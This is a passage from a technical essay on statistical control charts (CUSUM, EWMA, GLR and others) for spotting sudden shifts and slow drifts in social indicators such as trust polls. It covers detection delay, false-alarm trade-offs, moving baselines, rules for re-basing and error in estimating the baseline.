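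Statisticians have proposed dozens of more elaborate charts and reported that many of them outperform the plain EWMA or CUSUM. A double EWMA smooths the readings, then smooths the result. A mixed chart feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM, or the reverse. Knoth and colleagues (2023) argue that the reported gains come from unfair comparisons. Some studies tested only changes present from the first reading, some compared the new chart with a weak competitor, and some did both.

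The double EWMA has both problems. With λ = 0.1 and one false alarm per 200 readings, it detects a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in 57 readings on average, compared with 69 for a plain EWMA with the same λ. But smoothing twice gives the chart a longer memory, so a fair comparison uses a smaller λ for the plain chart. With λ = 0.05, the plain chart also takes 57 readings.

The double EWMA also gives its newest reading a weight of only 1%, while readings eight or nine periods old get nearly 4% each. This does little harm if the change was there from the start, because all the readings then reflect it. If the change comes later, the old readings dilute it. Knoth and colleagues simulated changes that began at the hundredth reading and found these average delays:

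| Shift (δ) | Plain EWMA (λ = 0.05) | Double EWMA (λ = 0.1) | Triple EWMA (λ = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.6 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| 1.1 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Their result for mixed charts is similar. The original comparison used a CUSUM with k = 0.5, which is too large an allowance for the small shifts where the mixed chart did well. Against a CUSUM with a suitable k, the mixed chart was still slightly faster to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, but only if the change came within the first five readings or so. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the plain CUSUM was faster no matter when the change began.

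The generally weighted moving average (GWMA) chart has an extra parameter that controls how quickly the weights fall. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021) count at least 66 papers on it in their critique, *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*. In one published comparison, the GWMA took 129 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, while an EWMA with λ = 0.25 took 170. Lowering λ to 0.152 reduced the EWMA's figure to 128 and made it faster than the GWMA at every larger shift in the comparison. The GWMA kept a slight advantage for late changes of more than two standard deviations, but this is of little use to an office looking for slow change. The GWMA also has to store every past reading, because it has no simple recursion.

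Some of the reported gains were errors. In 2011 Abbas and colleagues reported that an EWMA with an added rule about runs of readings detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in 34 readings. In 2015 they corrected the figure to 54, the same as for the standard EWMA, and explained that they had left a statement out of their simulation code.

Knoth and colleagues tested only five kinds of combined chart in detail, so they argue against the others mainly from how those charts weight old readings. Some users, such as an office that starts monitoring because it suspects a change is already under way, may also need fast detection from the first reading. But a plain EWMA with a small λ, or either plain chart with a head start, already provides this.

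## The trade between false alarms and delay

Lowering a chart's limit shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. Charts differ in how much delay they save for a given increase in false alarms. The table shows average run lengths for three common charts: a threshold rule at three standard deviations, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and an EWMA with λ = 0.1. Each chart tests for both rises and falls, and the change is present from the first reading.

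| Shift (δ) | Threshold rule | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The threshold column comes from NIST, the EWMA column from Lucas and Saccucci, and the CUSUM column from JMP. The CUSUM values match Lucas and Saccucci's own calculations at every shift that both sources cover. At the remaining shift, 0.25, David Siegmund's approximation, as given in Bourazas's slides, yields 140 instead of JMP's 139.

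The table makes the threshold rule look slightly better than it should, because the rule has the highest false alarm rate of the three. When Knoth (2021), in *Another look at synthetic-type control charts*, sets it to one false alarm per 500 readings, it takes 55 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation instead of 44.

The threshold rule detects large shifts faster than the CUSUM. A CUSUM at zero can't signal on its next reading unless that reading is at least 5.5 standard deviations from the baseline, whereas the threshold rule needs only three. JMP puts the crossover at about 2.5 standard deviations, though in its own figures the CUSUM is still slightly faster for that shift (3.11 readings against 3.24). At four standard deviations, the threshold rule takes 1.2 readings and the CUSUM 2.0. An office that chooses a CUSUM to look for slow change will therefore detect large shifts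 less than one reading later.

The delay of a CUSUM is also more predictable than that of a threshold rule. After a small shift, the standard deviation of a threshold rule's delay is about as large as its mean. *Multichart Schemes for Detecting Changes in Disease Incidence* describes a CUSUM that monitors a count averaging one case per period. If the average rises to two, the chart takes a mean of 11.8 periods to signal, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If it rises to only 1.25, the mean is 71 and the standard deviation is 59, so most of the advantage disappears when the shift is very small.

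### Which delay to minimise

As with the newer EWMA variants, a comparison of charts depends on when the change happens. Knoth studied synthetic charts, which signal when two readings fall beyond a limit of roughly two standard deviations within a few readings of each other. The popular versions were considered fast because of a built-in head start. Knoth found that once the head start wears off, the best of these designs spends more than 90% of its time in its slowest state. A plain EWMA detected a shift of one standard deviation faster, no matter when the shift came.

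Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proposed a criterion in 1971 that doesn't depend on the date of the change. Much of his early work on the subject arose from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden's criterion judges a chart by its worst case. For every possible date of the change, and every possible series of readings before it, there is an average delay from that point on. The longest of these is the chart's score, and the best chart is the one with the lowest score among all those with at least the required ARL0. In symbols, the task is to

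minimise sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν], subject to E_∞[T] ≥ γ.

Here T is the reading at which the chart signals, ν is the last reading before the change, and γ is the required ARL0. E_ν is the expected value if the change comes right after reading ν, and E_∞ is the expected value if the change never comes. The "ess sup" is the worst case over all histories of readings, ignoring any set of histories with probability zero.

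Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every ARL0. No other rule that uses only the readings so far has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false alarm rate.

In a set of slides, Bourazas states the result more strongly, saying that the CUSUM has the shortest ARL1 of any chart with the same ARL0. That is true only if ARL1 means the worst-case average delay. With an average of one false alarm per 500 readings and a shift of half a standard deviation present from the start, Lucas and Saccucci's EWMA with λ = 0.05 detects the shift in 28.8 readings on average, while a pair of CUSUMs tuned to that shift takes about 31. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because inertia makes the EWMA slower than the CUSUM in the worst case.

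Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful readings before the change. An office that has monitored for decades and restarted its chart after several false alarms might care more about the average delay for a change in the distant future. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the best chart for that purpose. A CUSUM finds the start date for the change that makes the readings most probable, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates.

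Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared the delays of the two procedures in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. With ARL0 = 500 and a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay for a change that comes long after monitoring starts is 8.5 readings for the CUSUM and 8.3 for Shiryaev–Roberts. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the delays are 141 and 129, but in the worst case the CUSUM has the shorter delay, 166 readings against 209. The difference is too small to matter for most indicators.

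### The delay law

How long must the wait be, even with the best chart? When false alarms are rare, the answer is approximately

delay ≈ ln(ARL0)/D,

where D is the information that each reading carries about the change. More exactly, D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change in a normal average, each reading scores δz − δ²/2. After the change z averages δ, so D = δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2.

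With a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, and a typical reading multiplies the odds that the indicator has changed by about 1.65 (e to the power 0.5). With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the factor is only 1.03, so it takes many more readings to reach the same odds.

The law follows from two facts about a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios with a limit of b. After the change, the total rises by D per reading on average, so it takes about b/D readings to reach the limit. When nothing has changed, the chance that the readings from any given start date ever become eᵇ times more probable under "changed" than under "unchanged" is at most 1 in eᵇ. False alarms are therefore at least eᵇ readings apart on average, so a limit of b = ln(ARL0) keeps the average gap at ARL0 readings or more.

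Xie and colleagues give the same expression as a lower bound on the delay of any chart or other detection rule, in the limit where false alarms become very rare. At realistic false alarm rates the expression is rough, as the next table shows. The calculated delays are for a one-sided CUSUM tuned to each shift. They come from Moustakides and colleagues, except those for δ = 0.25, which use Siegmund's approximation.

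| Shift (δ) | Law, ARL0 = 500 | Calculated | Law, ARL0 = 10,000 | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 199 | 65 | 295 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 1,243 | 166 | 1,842 | 605 |

The law overestimates the delay by about 40% for a shift of one standard deviation, and gives more than seven times the actual delay for a shift of a tenth of one. The last figure for ARL0 = 500 is impossible, since a chart that signals every 500 readings on average when nothing has changed won't take 1,243 to signal after a change. The estimates are too high because the law uses a limit of ln(ARL0), which is higher than necessary. For a shift of one standard deviation and ARL0 = 500, that limit is 6.2, but 4.4 is enough.

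A better rule of thumb follows from Siegmund's approximation:

delay ≈ (ln(D × ARL0) − 1)/D.

With ARL0 = 500, this gives 9, 25 and 56 readings for the first three shifts. It fails for the fourth, where D × ARL0 is only 2.5. That product is the information the readings carry over the average interval between false alarms. If it is not much larger than one, no setting of the chart will help. After a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, signals come only three times as often as false alarms did before it. For a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, Moustakides and colleagues calculate a delay of 433 readings, hardly shorter than the 500 between false alarms.

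### Two consequences

Because D is proportional to the square of the shift, the law implies that halving the shift quadruples the delay. The real increase is smaller at ordinary false alarm rates. Reducing the shift from one standard deviation to half a standard deviation multiplies the calculated delay by 2.9 when ARL0 is 500 and by 3.3 when it is 10,000.

The same relationship holds when measurement improves. Polling 2,400 people a month instead of 600 cuts the CUSUM's delay in detecting a one-point fall in trust from about 25 months to 9. If all the noise comes from sampling, four weekly polls of 600 provide as much information per month as one poll of 2,400, because the amount of information depends on the total number of respondents.

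Second, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed ln(10)/D, or about 2.3/D, readings to the delay. That is 4.6 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 18.4 for a shift of half that size. The law is accurate for this increase, even though it overstates the total delay. In calculations by Moustakides and colleagues, raising ARL0 from 500 to 5,000 adds 4.6 readings for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller.

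Raising ARL0 from 500 to 5,000 lengthens the detection delay far more for a threshold rule than for a CUSUM. A rule with a single upper limit takes about 33 readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation when ARL0 is 500, and about 180 when it is 5,000. The CUSUM's delay increases from about 9 readings to 13.

The fixed amount can be large, though. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, raising the average interval between false alarms from 500 to 5,000 readings adds about 66 readings to the CUSUM's delay, or five and a half years of monthly polls.

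### What the theorem assumes

Moustakides's theorem and the delay law both assume that the readings are independent, which many social indicators are not. They also assume that the office knows the distribution of the readings before and after the change. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from another statistics software company, notes that its run-length calculator also treats the baseline as known, although in practice it probably isn't.

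Knowing the distribution after the change means knowing the size of the shift in advance. A wrong guess adds a moderate delay. The CUSUM in the first table is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation and takes 38 readings to detect a shift of half that size. A CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 30. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two an office should choose if it doesn't know what size of shift to expect.

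It also assumes that the change happens all at once, so every later reading comes from the same new distribution. The calculated delays are therefore too short for a harm that builds up year by year.

### From readings to years

A delay of 25 readings is about two years for a monthly poll but 25 years for an annual survey. An annual survey doesn't need the same ARL0 as a monthly poll, however, because one false alarm in 500 readings would mean one in 500 years. Allowing one false alarm in 50 years cuts the CUSUM's detection delay from 8.9 years to 4.6 for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 25 years to 10.6 for a shift of half a standard deviation. It would make sense to set the false alarm rate in years, then convert it to readings.

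With monthly readings and ARL0 = 370, false alarms come 31 years apart on average, but there is still a 28% chance of at least one within ten years, since the chance of none is 0.9973 to the power 120, or 72%. Half of all first false alarms come within about 21 years, and the average is higher because a few waits are very long. Reducing the ten-year risk to 5% would take an ARL0 of about 2,340 months.

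### Many indicators

Few offices would monitor only one number. Even for a single indicator, the CUSUMs for rises and for falls can each give a false alarm. Bourazas gives the rule for combining them:

1/ARL = 1/ARL⁺ + 1/ARL⁻.

For the pair to give one false alarm per 500 readings, each one-sided chart must be set to give one per 1,000. By the delay law, this should add ln(2)/D readings to the delay, or 1.4 for a shift of one standard deviation. The calculated delay rises by that amount, from 8.9 to 10.3 readings.

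False alarm rates add up in the same way across separate indicators. If an office runs fifty monthly charts, each with ARL0 = 500, it will get a false alarm about every ten months even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one in any given year is about 70%. A regulator that monitors many hospitals at once has the same problem on a larger scale.

Relationships between the indicators affect when false alarms occur, but not their average number. If all fifty indicators come from the same monthly survey, one unrepresentative sample can push several charts over their limits at once. The office could easily mistake this cluster of alarms for strong evidence of change, when they all result from the same sampling error.

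One remedy is to set the false alarm rate for the whole collection. For the fifty charts together to give one false alarm per 500 months, each needs an ARL0 of 25,000 months. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then rises from about 9 months to 17, and the delay for a shift of half a standard deviation rises from about 25 months to 56. An office that wants to detect large shifts could accept this, but one that wants to detect small shifts would do better to monitor fewer indicators or find an easier way to check alarms.

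### Setting the limit by cost

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) describes change detection as a trade between the losses from late detection and from false alarms. In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version in which the change is equally likely to begin at each reading. His chart updates the probability that a change has happened and signals when that probability passes a threshold. It has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. An office that used it would have to say beforehand how often it expects real changes, which is hard to do for something like public trust.

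Costs can also set the limit of an ordinary CUSUM. SAS, which also makes statistics software, lists "economic design" as one of three main methods, along with fixing run lengths and fixing error probabilities. A simple version needs only three quantities. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, C the cost of each month that a real shift goes unnoticed, and M the average number of months between real shifts. The long-run cost per month is then roughly

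F/ARL0 + C × delay/M.

Raising ARL0 by 1% reduces the first term by 1% and lengthens the delay by about 0.01/D months. The saving and the extra cost are equal when

ARL0 = F × D × M/C.

Suppose that trust shifts by one standard deviation about once every 20 years, so M is 240 months, and that investigating a false alarm is as bad as four months of unnoticed decline. With D = 0.5, the best ARL0 is 4 × 0.5 × 240 = 480 months. In that time the office would get, on average, one false alarm and two real ones.

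The formula shows why the first response to an alarm should take few resources. If staff could dismiss most false alarms by checking the data and the survey method, the average harm from one might fall to that of half a month of unnoticed decline. The best ARL0 would then be 60 months, and the chart would detect the shift in about five months instead of nine. But four out of five alarms would be false, and staff might learn to ignore them, as Boning says many factories do with the first alarm. F should include the harm from this loss of attention.

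The best limit is lower for smaller shifts. If the harm is proportional to the size of the shift, halving the shift halves C but divides D by four, so the best ARL0 falls by half. An office that keeps the conventional false alarm rate while looking for ever smaller changes will therefore wait too long to signal.

For most societal indicators, C and M will be guesses. With a CUSUM, a guess that makes ARL0 ten times too high adds only about five months of delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, but several years for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. An office can also use the formula in reverse to find the judgement implied by a conventional ARL0. In this example, adopting the usual ARL0 of 370 means treating a false alarm as being as bad as about three months of undetected decline.

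Average loss is a poor guide if the harm becomes hard to reverse after some point. A chart with an average delay of two years will sometimes take four, and a four-year delay may cause far more than twice the damage of a two-year delay. In that case the office should set the limit by the chance that the alarm comes after that point, which means accepting more false alarms than the formula's limit would produce.

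## Gradual drift and moving baselines

The run lengths so far assume a sudden step, but most worries about society concern gradual drift. Suppose that trust falls by 0.02 standard deviations a month, or about half a percentage point a year in the monthly poll. The office runs a CUSUM for falls with k = 0.25 and h = 8, which gives a false alarm about every 740 readings. If there were no noise, the allowance would cancel the decline for the first 12 readings. Reading 13 would add 0.01 to the total, and each later reading would add 0.02 more than the one before. The total would pass 8 at reading 41, when average trust had fallen by 0.82 standard deviations, or 1.6 percentage points.

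For a drift of θ per reading, the decline takes k/θ readings to outgrow the allowance. After m more readings the total is about θm²/2, which reaches h when m = √(2h/θ). Without noise, then,

delay ≈ k/θ + √(2h/θ).

Noise shortens the wait for a signal because chance often lifts the total above zero while the drift is still smaller than the allowance, and the restart limits how far readings in the opposite direction can pull it down. F. F. Gan calculated the average run lengths for this chart in 1992, and Knoth's software manual reprints them. The last column of the table is the drift multiplied by one less than the average run length, because Gan's drift begins after the first reading.

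| Drift per reading (θ) | Trust lost per year | Delay without noise | Average run length | Change by then (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 points | 376 | 187 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 0.12 points | 107 | 76 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 points | 65 | 52 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 points | 41 | 35 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 points | 23 | 21 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 points | 15 | 15 | 1.4 |

Halving the rate of drift lengthens the wait for a signal by only about half, whereas halving the size of a sudden step roughly triples it. This is because a drift keeps moving the average further from its starting point, so the chart signals a slower drift later but after a smaller total change. The slowest drifts are a partial exception, because many of their signals would have come by chance anyway. For a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per reading, Gan gives a wait of 475 readings, by which time the average has moved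 only 0.05 standard deviations.

The dating method from the CUSUM section is also less accurate here. In the example without noise, the total last equals zero at reading 12, so the office would date the start of the decline a year too late.

### How the other charts compare

Statisticians had thoroughly documented run lengths after a step before they paid much attention to trends. *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* (Bissell, 1984) gives run lengths under a trend for several well-known procedures, because people often use the charts where the real change is gradual. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) extends the comparison to EWMA charts and to threshold rules combined with rules about runs. The run lengths below come from the 1991 paper, for charts that all give one false alarm per 465 readings. The middle column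 adds the rule about four of the last five readings, with wider limits to keep the false alarm rate the same.

| Drift per reading | Threshold rule | With four-of-five rule | EWMA (λ = 0.133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 105 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 73 | 54 |
| 0.032 | 44 | 34 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.32 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The EWMA's advantage over a threshold rule is much smaller under drift than after a step. After a step of half a standard deviation, a threshold rule with this false alarm rate takes about 190 readings to signal and the EWMA takes 33. Under a drift of 0.01, the figures are 96 and 54. The gap is smaller because the drift eventually becomes a large shift, which a threshold rule detects well. In the trust poll, the threshold rule signals after eight years, when 1.9 points have been lost, and the EWMA signals after four and a half years,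 when 1.1 points have been lost. The EWMA is still better, but an office that read only the step tables would overestimate its advantage.

The choice of settings also matters less. In 2009, Zou, Liu and Wang compared one-sided charts set to give one false alarm per 1,730 readings, and Knoth reprints their run lengths. Under a drift of 0.001, a CUSUM takes 231 readings to signal with k = 0.25 and 317 with k = 0.75. Under a drift of 0.05, both take about 23. For faster drifts, k = 0.75 is faster, but by no more than 1.5 readings. Under a drift of 0.5, it takes 5.2 readings, compared with 6.6 for k = 0.25. An EWMA with λ = 0.035 does about as well as the CUSUM with k = 0.25 throughout, and slightly better for the slowest drifts. An office that expects a slow drift can therefore choose a small k or a small λ without much deliberation.

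Reducing false alarms also adds fairly little delay. Gan's chart and the later study's CUSUM with k = 0.25 differ only in their limits, 8 and 9.66. The higher limit cuts the frequency of false alarms by more than half and delays detection of a drift of 0.01 by about six readings.

The popular trend rule, which signals when several readings in a row each rise or each fall, is nearly worthless for detecting drift. Davis and Woodall (1988) studied its performance under a linear shift. Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, simulated it for the simple line graphs that hospitals use and called it "virtually useless" for detecting linear drift. The rule does poorly because the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a drift of 0.02 raises the chance that the next reading is higher from 50% to only 50.6%. Rules that compare readings with a centre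 line did much better in the simulations, because the distance from the line grows as the drift continues.

### A chart for a linear trend

For a drift that begins after reading τ, the average j readings later is θj instead of a constant δ. Putting that into the log-likelihood ratio from the CUSUM section gives the reading a score of

θj·z − θ²j²/2.

The office knows neither the start date nor the rate. A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart deals with this by trying every start date and using the rate that fits best for each. Setting the derivative of the summed scores to zero gives that rate, and substituting it back gives the evidence for the start date:

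θ̂ = Σjz / Σj², evidence = (Σjz)² / (2Σj²).

The chart measures the evidence for a drift from each possible start date and signals when the largest value passes a limit. The newest readings get the most weight because the drift should be largest by then. Each reading's weight depends on the assumed start date, so there is no short recursion like Page's. The office has to redo the sums every month, which is no burden for a monthly poll.

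In the fourteen polls on distrust, the best-fitting drift starts at reading 3 and rises by 0.12 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point, a month. Its evidence is 4.9, compared with 5.3 for the best-fitting step, which starts at reading 7. The polls are therefore about 1.5 times as probable under the best step as under the best drift, a very small difference even though the series was built with a step. Fourteen readings were enough to trigger an alarm but are too few to show whether distrust jumped or rose gradually, and the two fits put the start of the change four months apart.

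*A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) compares a GLR chart designed for linear drifts with one designed for step changes. When the change was a linear drift, the drift chart detected it sooner over a wide range of rates and estimated its start more accurately. It also requires only a control limit, without the k of a CUSUM chart or the λ of an EWMA chart. When it signals, it estimates when the drift began and how fast the mean is changing.

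Whether a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart detects gradual change faster than a plain CUSUM depends on how well the office has guessed the size of the shift. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, studied changes that build up or fade and then settle at a constant level. They proved that, as false alarms become very rare, a GLR chart detects such changes faster than a CUSUM unless the final level is exactly the shift the CUSUM is tuned to. In their simulations at an ordinary false alarm rate, the GLR chart was not always faster. With an average of 870 readings between false alarms, a CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation took 11.9 readings to detect a change that settled at 0.94 standard deviations, and the GLR chart took 14.8. For a change that settled at 0.31 standard deviations, both took about 94 readings.

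These were not endless linear drifts, but a similar pattern is likely for drifts of that kind. A plain CUSUM chart with a small allowance detects slow drift well, so the trend chart may not detect it much sooner. The better reason to run a trend chart is probably that it estimates how fast the indicator is drifting and when the drift began. Telling a minister that "trust has been falling by half a point a year since about 2023" is more useful than reporting a CUSUM of 8.3. The linear form is a guess, though, and would fit badly if the decline came in bursts.

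### How a moving baseline hides a drift

All these charts measure readings against a fixed baseline. Many offices would rather compare each reading with recent ones, since a baseline from fifteen years ago looks out of date. But if the indicator is drifting, a baseline of recent readings drifts with it, and the chart can fail to detect the change.

Suppose the office compares each poll with the mean of the previous w polls. Those polls are between 1 and w months old, so their average age is (w + 1)/2 months. Under a steady drift, the baseline therefore lags behind the newest reading by

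θ(w + 1)/2.

With θ = 0.02 and w = 20, the lag grows to 0.02 × 10.5 = 0.21 standard deviations over the first 20 months and then stays there. After ten years trust would have fallen by 4.8 points, yet each poll would still be only 0.42 points below its baseline on average. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 subtracts more than this lag at every reading, so the evidence doesn't build up however far trust falls. If the decline ended, the baseline would catch up within 20 months and the chart would show no sign of the decline.

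The same reasoning covers any baseline built from past readings. If a is the average age of the readings in it, weighted by how much each counts, a steady drift looks like a constant shift of θa. The evidence fails to accumulate whenever

θa < k.

For an EWMA baseline, a is 1/λ. The next table shows, for each baseline, the fastest decline in trust that a CUSUM with k = 0.25 would fail to detect.

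| Baseline | Average age (a) | Hides declines slower than |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 5 months | 1.2 points a year |
| Previous 12 polls | 6.5 months | 0.9 points a year |
| Previous 20 polls | 10.5 months | 0.6 points a year |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 20 months | 0.3 points a year |
| Previous 60 polls | 30.5 months | 0.2 points a year |

Noise will still set off the chart now and then. If we treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly right, Siegmund's approximation gives a signal about every 110 readings for the 20-poll baseline, compared with every 740 when nothing is changing. Trust would fall more than four points over those 110 readings. With the fixed baseline, the chart signals after 35 readings on average.

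Raising the limit makes the difference much larger. Han and Tsung proved that the CUSUM's delay grows exponentially with its limit once a shift has settled below the allowance, but only in proportion to the limit when the shift is above the allowance. By the same approximation, doubling h to 16 would lengthen the wait with the moving baseline from about 110 readings to about 490. With the fixed baseline and no noise, the wait would increase from 41 readings to 53.

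Some charts have a moving baseline by design. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) centre the limits for each reading on the previous value of an EWMA. They intend this for autocorrelated data such as processor temperatures, where the EWMA forecasts the next reading well, and they list greater sensitivity to gradual drift among the benefits. But the lag formula suggests the chart would be less sensitive to a steady drift. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.02, readings would sit only 0.1 standard deviations from the centre line, well inside the usual limits. Their tests concentrate on moderate and large changes, which suit the design better.

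One version of their chart also suppresses further signals for a set number of readings after each alarm, while the process moves to its new operating level. This prevents repeated alarms about one event, but the new level becomes the baseline without anyone deciding that it is acceptable. That may be fine for monitoring a processor, but it is a poor way to handle a fall in public trust.

A baseline can also move when the indicator is calculated, before anyone charts it. If an exam board sets the pass mark each year so that 70% of candidates pass, the pass rate will stay at 70% even if candidates' ability changes. No chart can recover the drift from that series. An analyst would need the raw marks on questions that stayed the same from year to year.

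### When the baseline never moves

With a frozen baseline, a chart will eventually signal any lasting change larger than the allowance, including changes that nobody minds. For example, the share of drivers who can find their way with a paper map has presumably fallen since satellite navigation became common. A chart with a 1990s baseline would correctly signal that decline, even though the loss may not be worth acting on.

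The alarms also continue after somebody has answered that question. If a skill settles one standard deviation below its old average, a pair of CUSUMs with k = 0.5 and h = 5 will signal about every ten readings for as long as it stays there, even if the office resets the total to zero each time. Staff will stop reading a chart like that and miss a further decline, because the new alarms look like the earlier ones. Any error in the original baseline estimate also stays in the chart.

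The baseline has to be able to move, but not merely because the indicator did. Steiner and colleagues' surgical CUSUM is a good model because it adjusts for each patient's condition before the operation, not for the recent death rate. An office could likewise adjust a trust poll for the age of the population, or a skill test for who took it. Fitting a trend line to the indicator's own past is riskier. If trust was already falling during the years used for the fit, further decline at that rate will count as normal.

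Where no such adjustment is available, an office can keep two baselines, a fixed reference period and a moving average of, for example, the last two years. The moving baseline suits sudden changes. A recession alarm such as the Sahm rule can use one because unemployment rises quickly in a recession. A signal against only the fixed baseline suggests a slow drift, or an old change that the moving baseline has already absorbed. If the signal is only against the moving baseline, the indicator has changed recently but may still be close to where it started, for example because trust is recovering after a long decline. Using two baselines adds a second source of false alarms, so both charts need somewhat higher limits.

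### Rules for re-basing

The office will eventually want to re-base the chart, which means replacing the fixed baseline with the indicator's new level. Resetting the chart only returns the total to zero. Readings are still compared with the old average, so a lasting shift will set off the chart again.

Resetting a baseline involves judging whether a change is acceptable, so a named person or body should make the decision and record it. The record needs the old and new baselines, the readings behind the new one, the cause of the change as far as it is known, and the reason for accepting it. Explaining why a change happened doesn't justify accepting it. For example, "People no longer practise this because software does it" explains a decline in a skill, but leaves open whether anyone will need the skill when the software fails.

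If the CUSUM stands at 6 and the alarm threshold is 8, re-basing to the last two years' average discards evidence of a decline just before the alarm. Forbidding re-basing while the total is high would be safer, unless the cause is a documented change in the measurement, such as a new question. In that case, the office should ask both versions of the question for a while to tell how much of the change came from the wording.

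A baseline can drift even when each decision to reset it is reasonable. Under the drift of 0.02, the chart signals after about 35 months, when trust has fallen by 1.4 points. Suppose the office investigates, finds nothing alarming about so small a fall, and re-bases the chart to the current level. If it does the same after each alarm, trust will have fallen by four points after three alarms and about nine years, but the chart will show no signal because it measures only the change since the last re-basing.

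To catch this, the office also has to chart the total change since the first baseline, and never re-base that chart. It can plot the average of the last 24 polls minus the original 40%. The sampling noise in this average is about 0.4 points, so a four-point fall would be unmistakable, though the average lags by about a year. The office could also set a limit in advance, say three points, on the total change it may accept on its own authority. In the example, the third request to re-base would exceed that limit and go to someone else, such as a parliamentary committee, with the two earlier decisions attached.

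## Short, correlated and revised data

The run lengths given so far assume that the office knows the baseline exactly, that successive readings are independent and that the method of measurement never changes. Social data often violate all three assumptions, and a chart designed to detect small shifts is especially sensitive to these violations.

### Estimating a baseline from few readings

The average of m independent readings has a standard error of 1/√m times the standard deviation of a single reading. After 20 monthly polls, the error is typically about 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.45 points of trust. This is small compared with the monthly noise, but it shifts every later comparison in the same direction, so a CUSUM accumulates it.

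The last section's CUSUM for falls in trust used k = 0.25 and h = 8. If the true average is 40% but the 20 polls average 40.45%, the chart gives a false alarm about every 100 readings instead of every 740, according to Siegmund's approximation. If they average 39.55%, the chart takes about 72 months to detect a real one-point fall instead of 29. Errors at least this large occur about a third of the time. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 points) would take 400 readings, or 33 years of monthly polls.

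Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated this problem for a CUSUM meant to give one false alarm per 100 readings. With a baseline of 50 readings, there was a more than 20% chance that the true ARL0 was below 50. Even with 1,000 baseline readings, the error had a substantial effect.

EWMA charts have the same problem. Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019), in *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, studied charts with λ = 0.1 and a target of one false alarm per 500 readings. When the baseline came from 30 samples of five measurements each, one chart in twenty had a true ARL0 of 50 or less. Such a chart gives at least ten times as many false alarms as staff expect, which is a practical problem. They calculate that an office would need more than 10,000 baseline samples to be 90% sure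 of meeting the target. The number is this high partly because the criterion is strict, since even a tiny error leaves roughly half of all charts slightly below the target.

The settings that suit slow change need the most baseline data. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) explains that a small error in the baseline average soon causes a false alarm on a CUSUM or EWMA chart tuned to small shifts. A Shewhart chart is more sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. With 20 readings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%. If it is 16% too low, a Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about every 87 readings instead of every 370.

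An office can compensate for error in its baseline by raising the limit. Gandy and Kvaløy draw many artificial baselines from the past data, work out how far off the limit would have been for each, and add enough margin that 90% of charts meet the target. In their simulations, this delayed detection only slightly. The margin protects against false alarms, but it doesn't help when baseline error hides a real decline.

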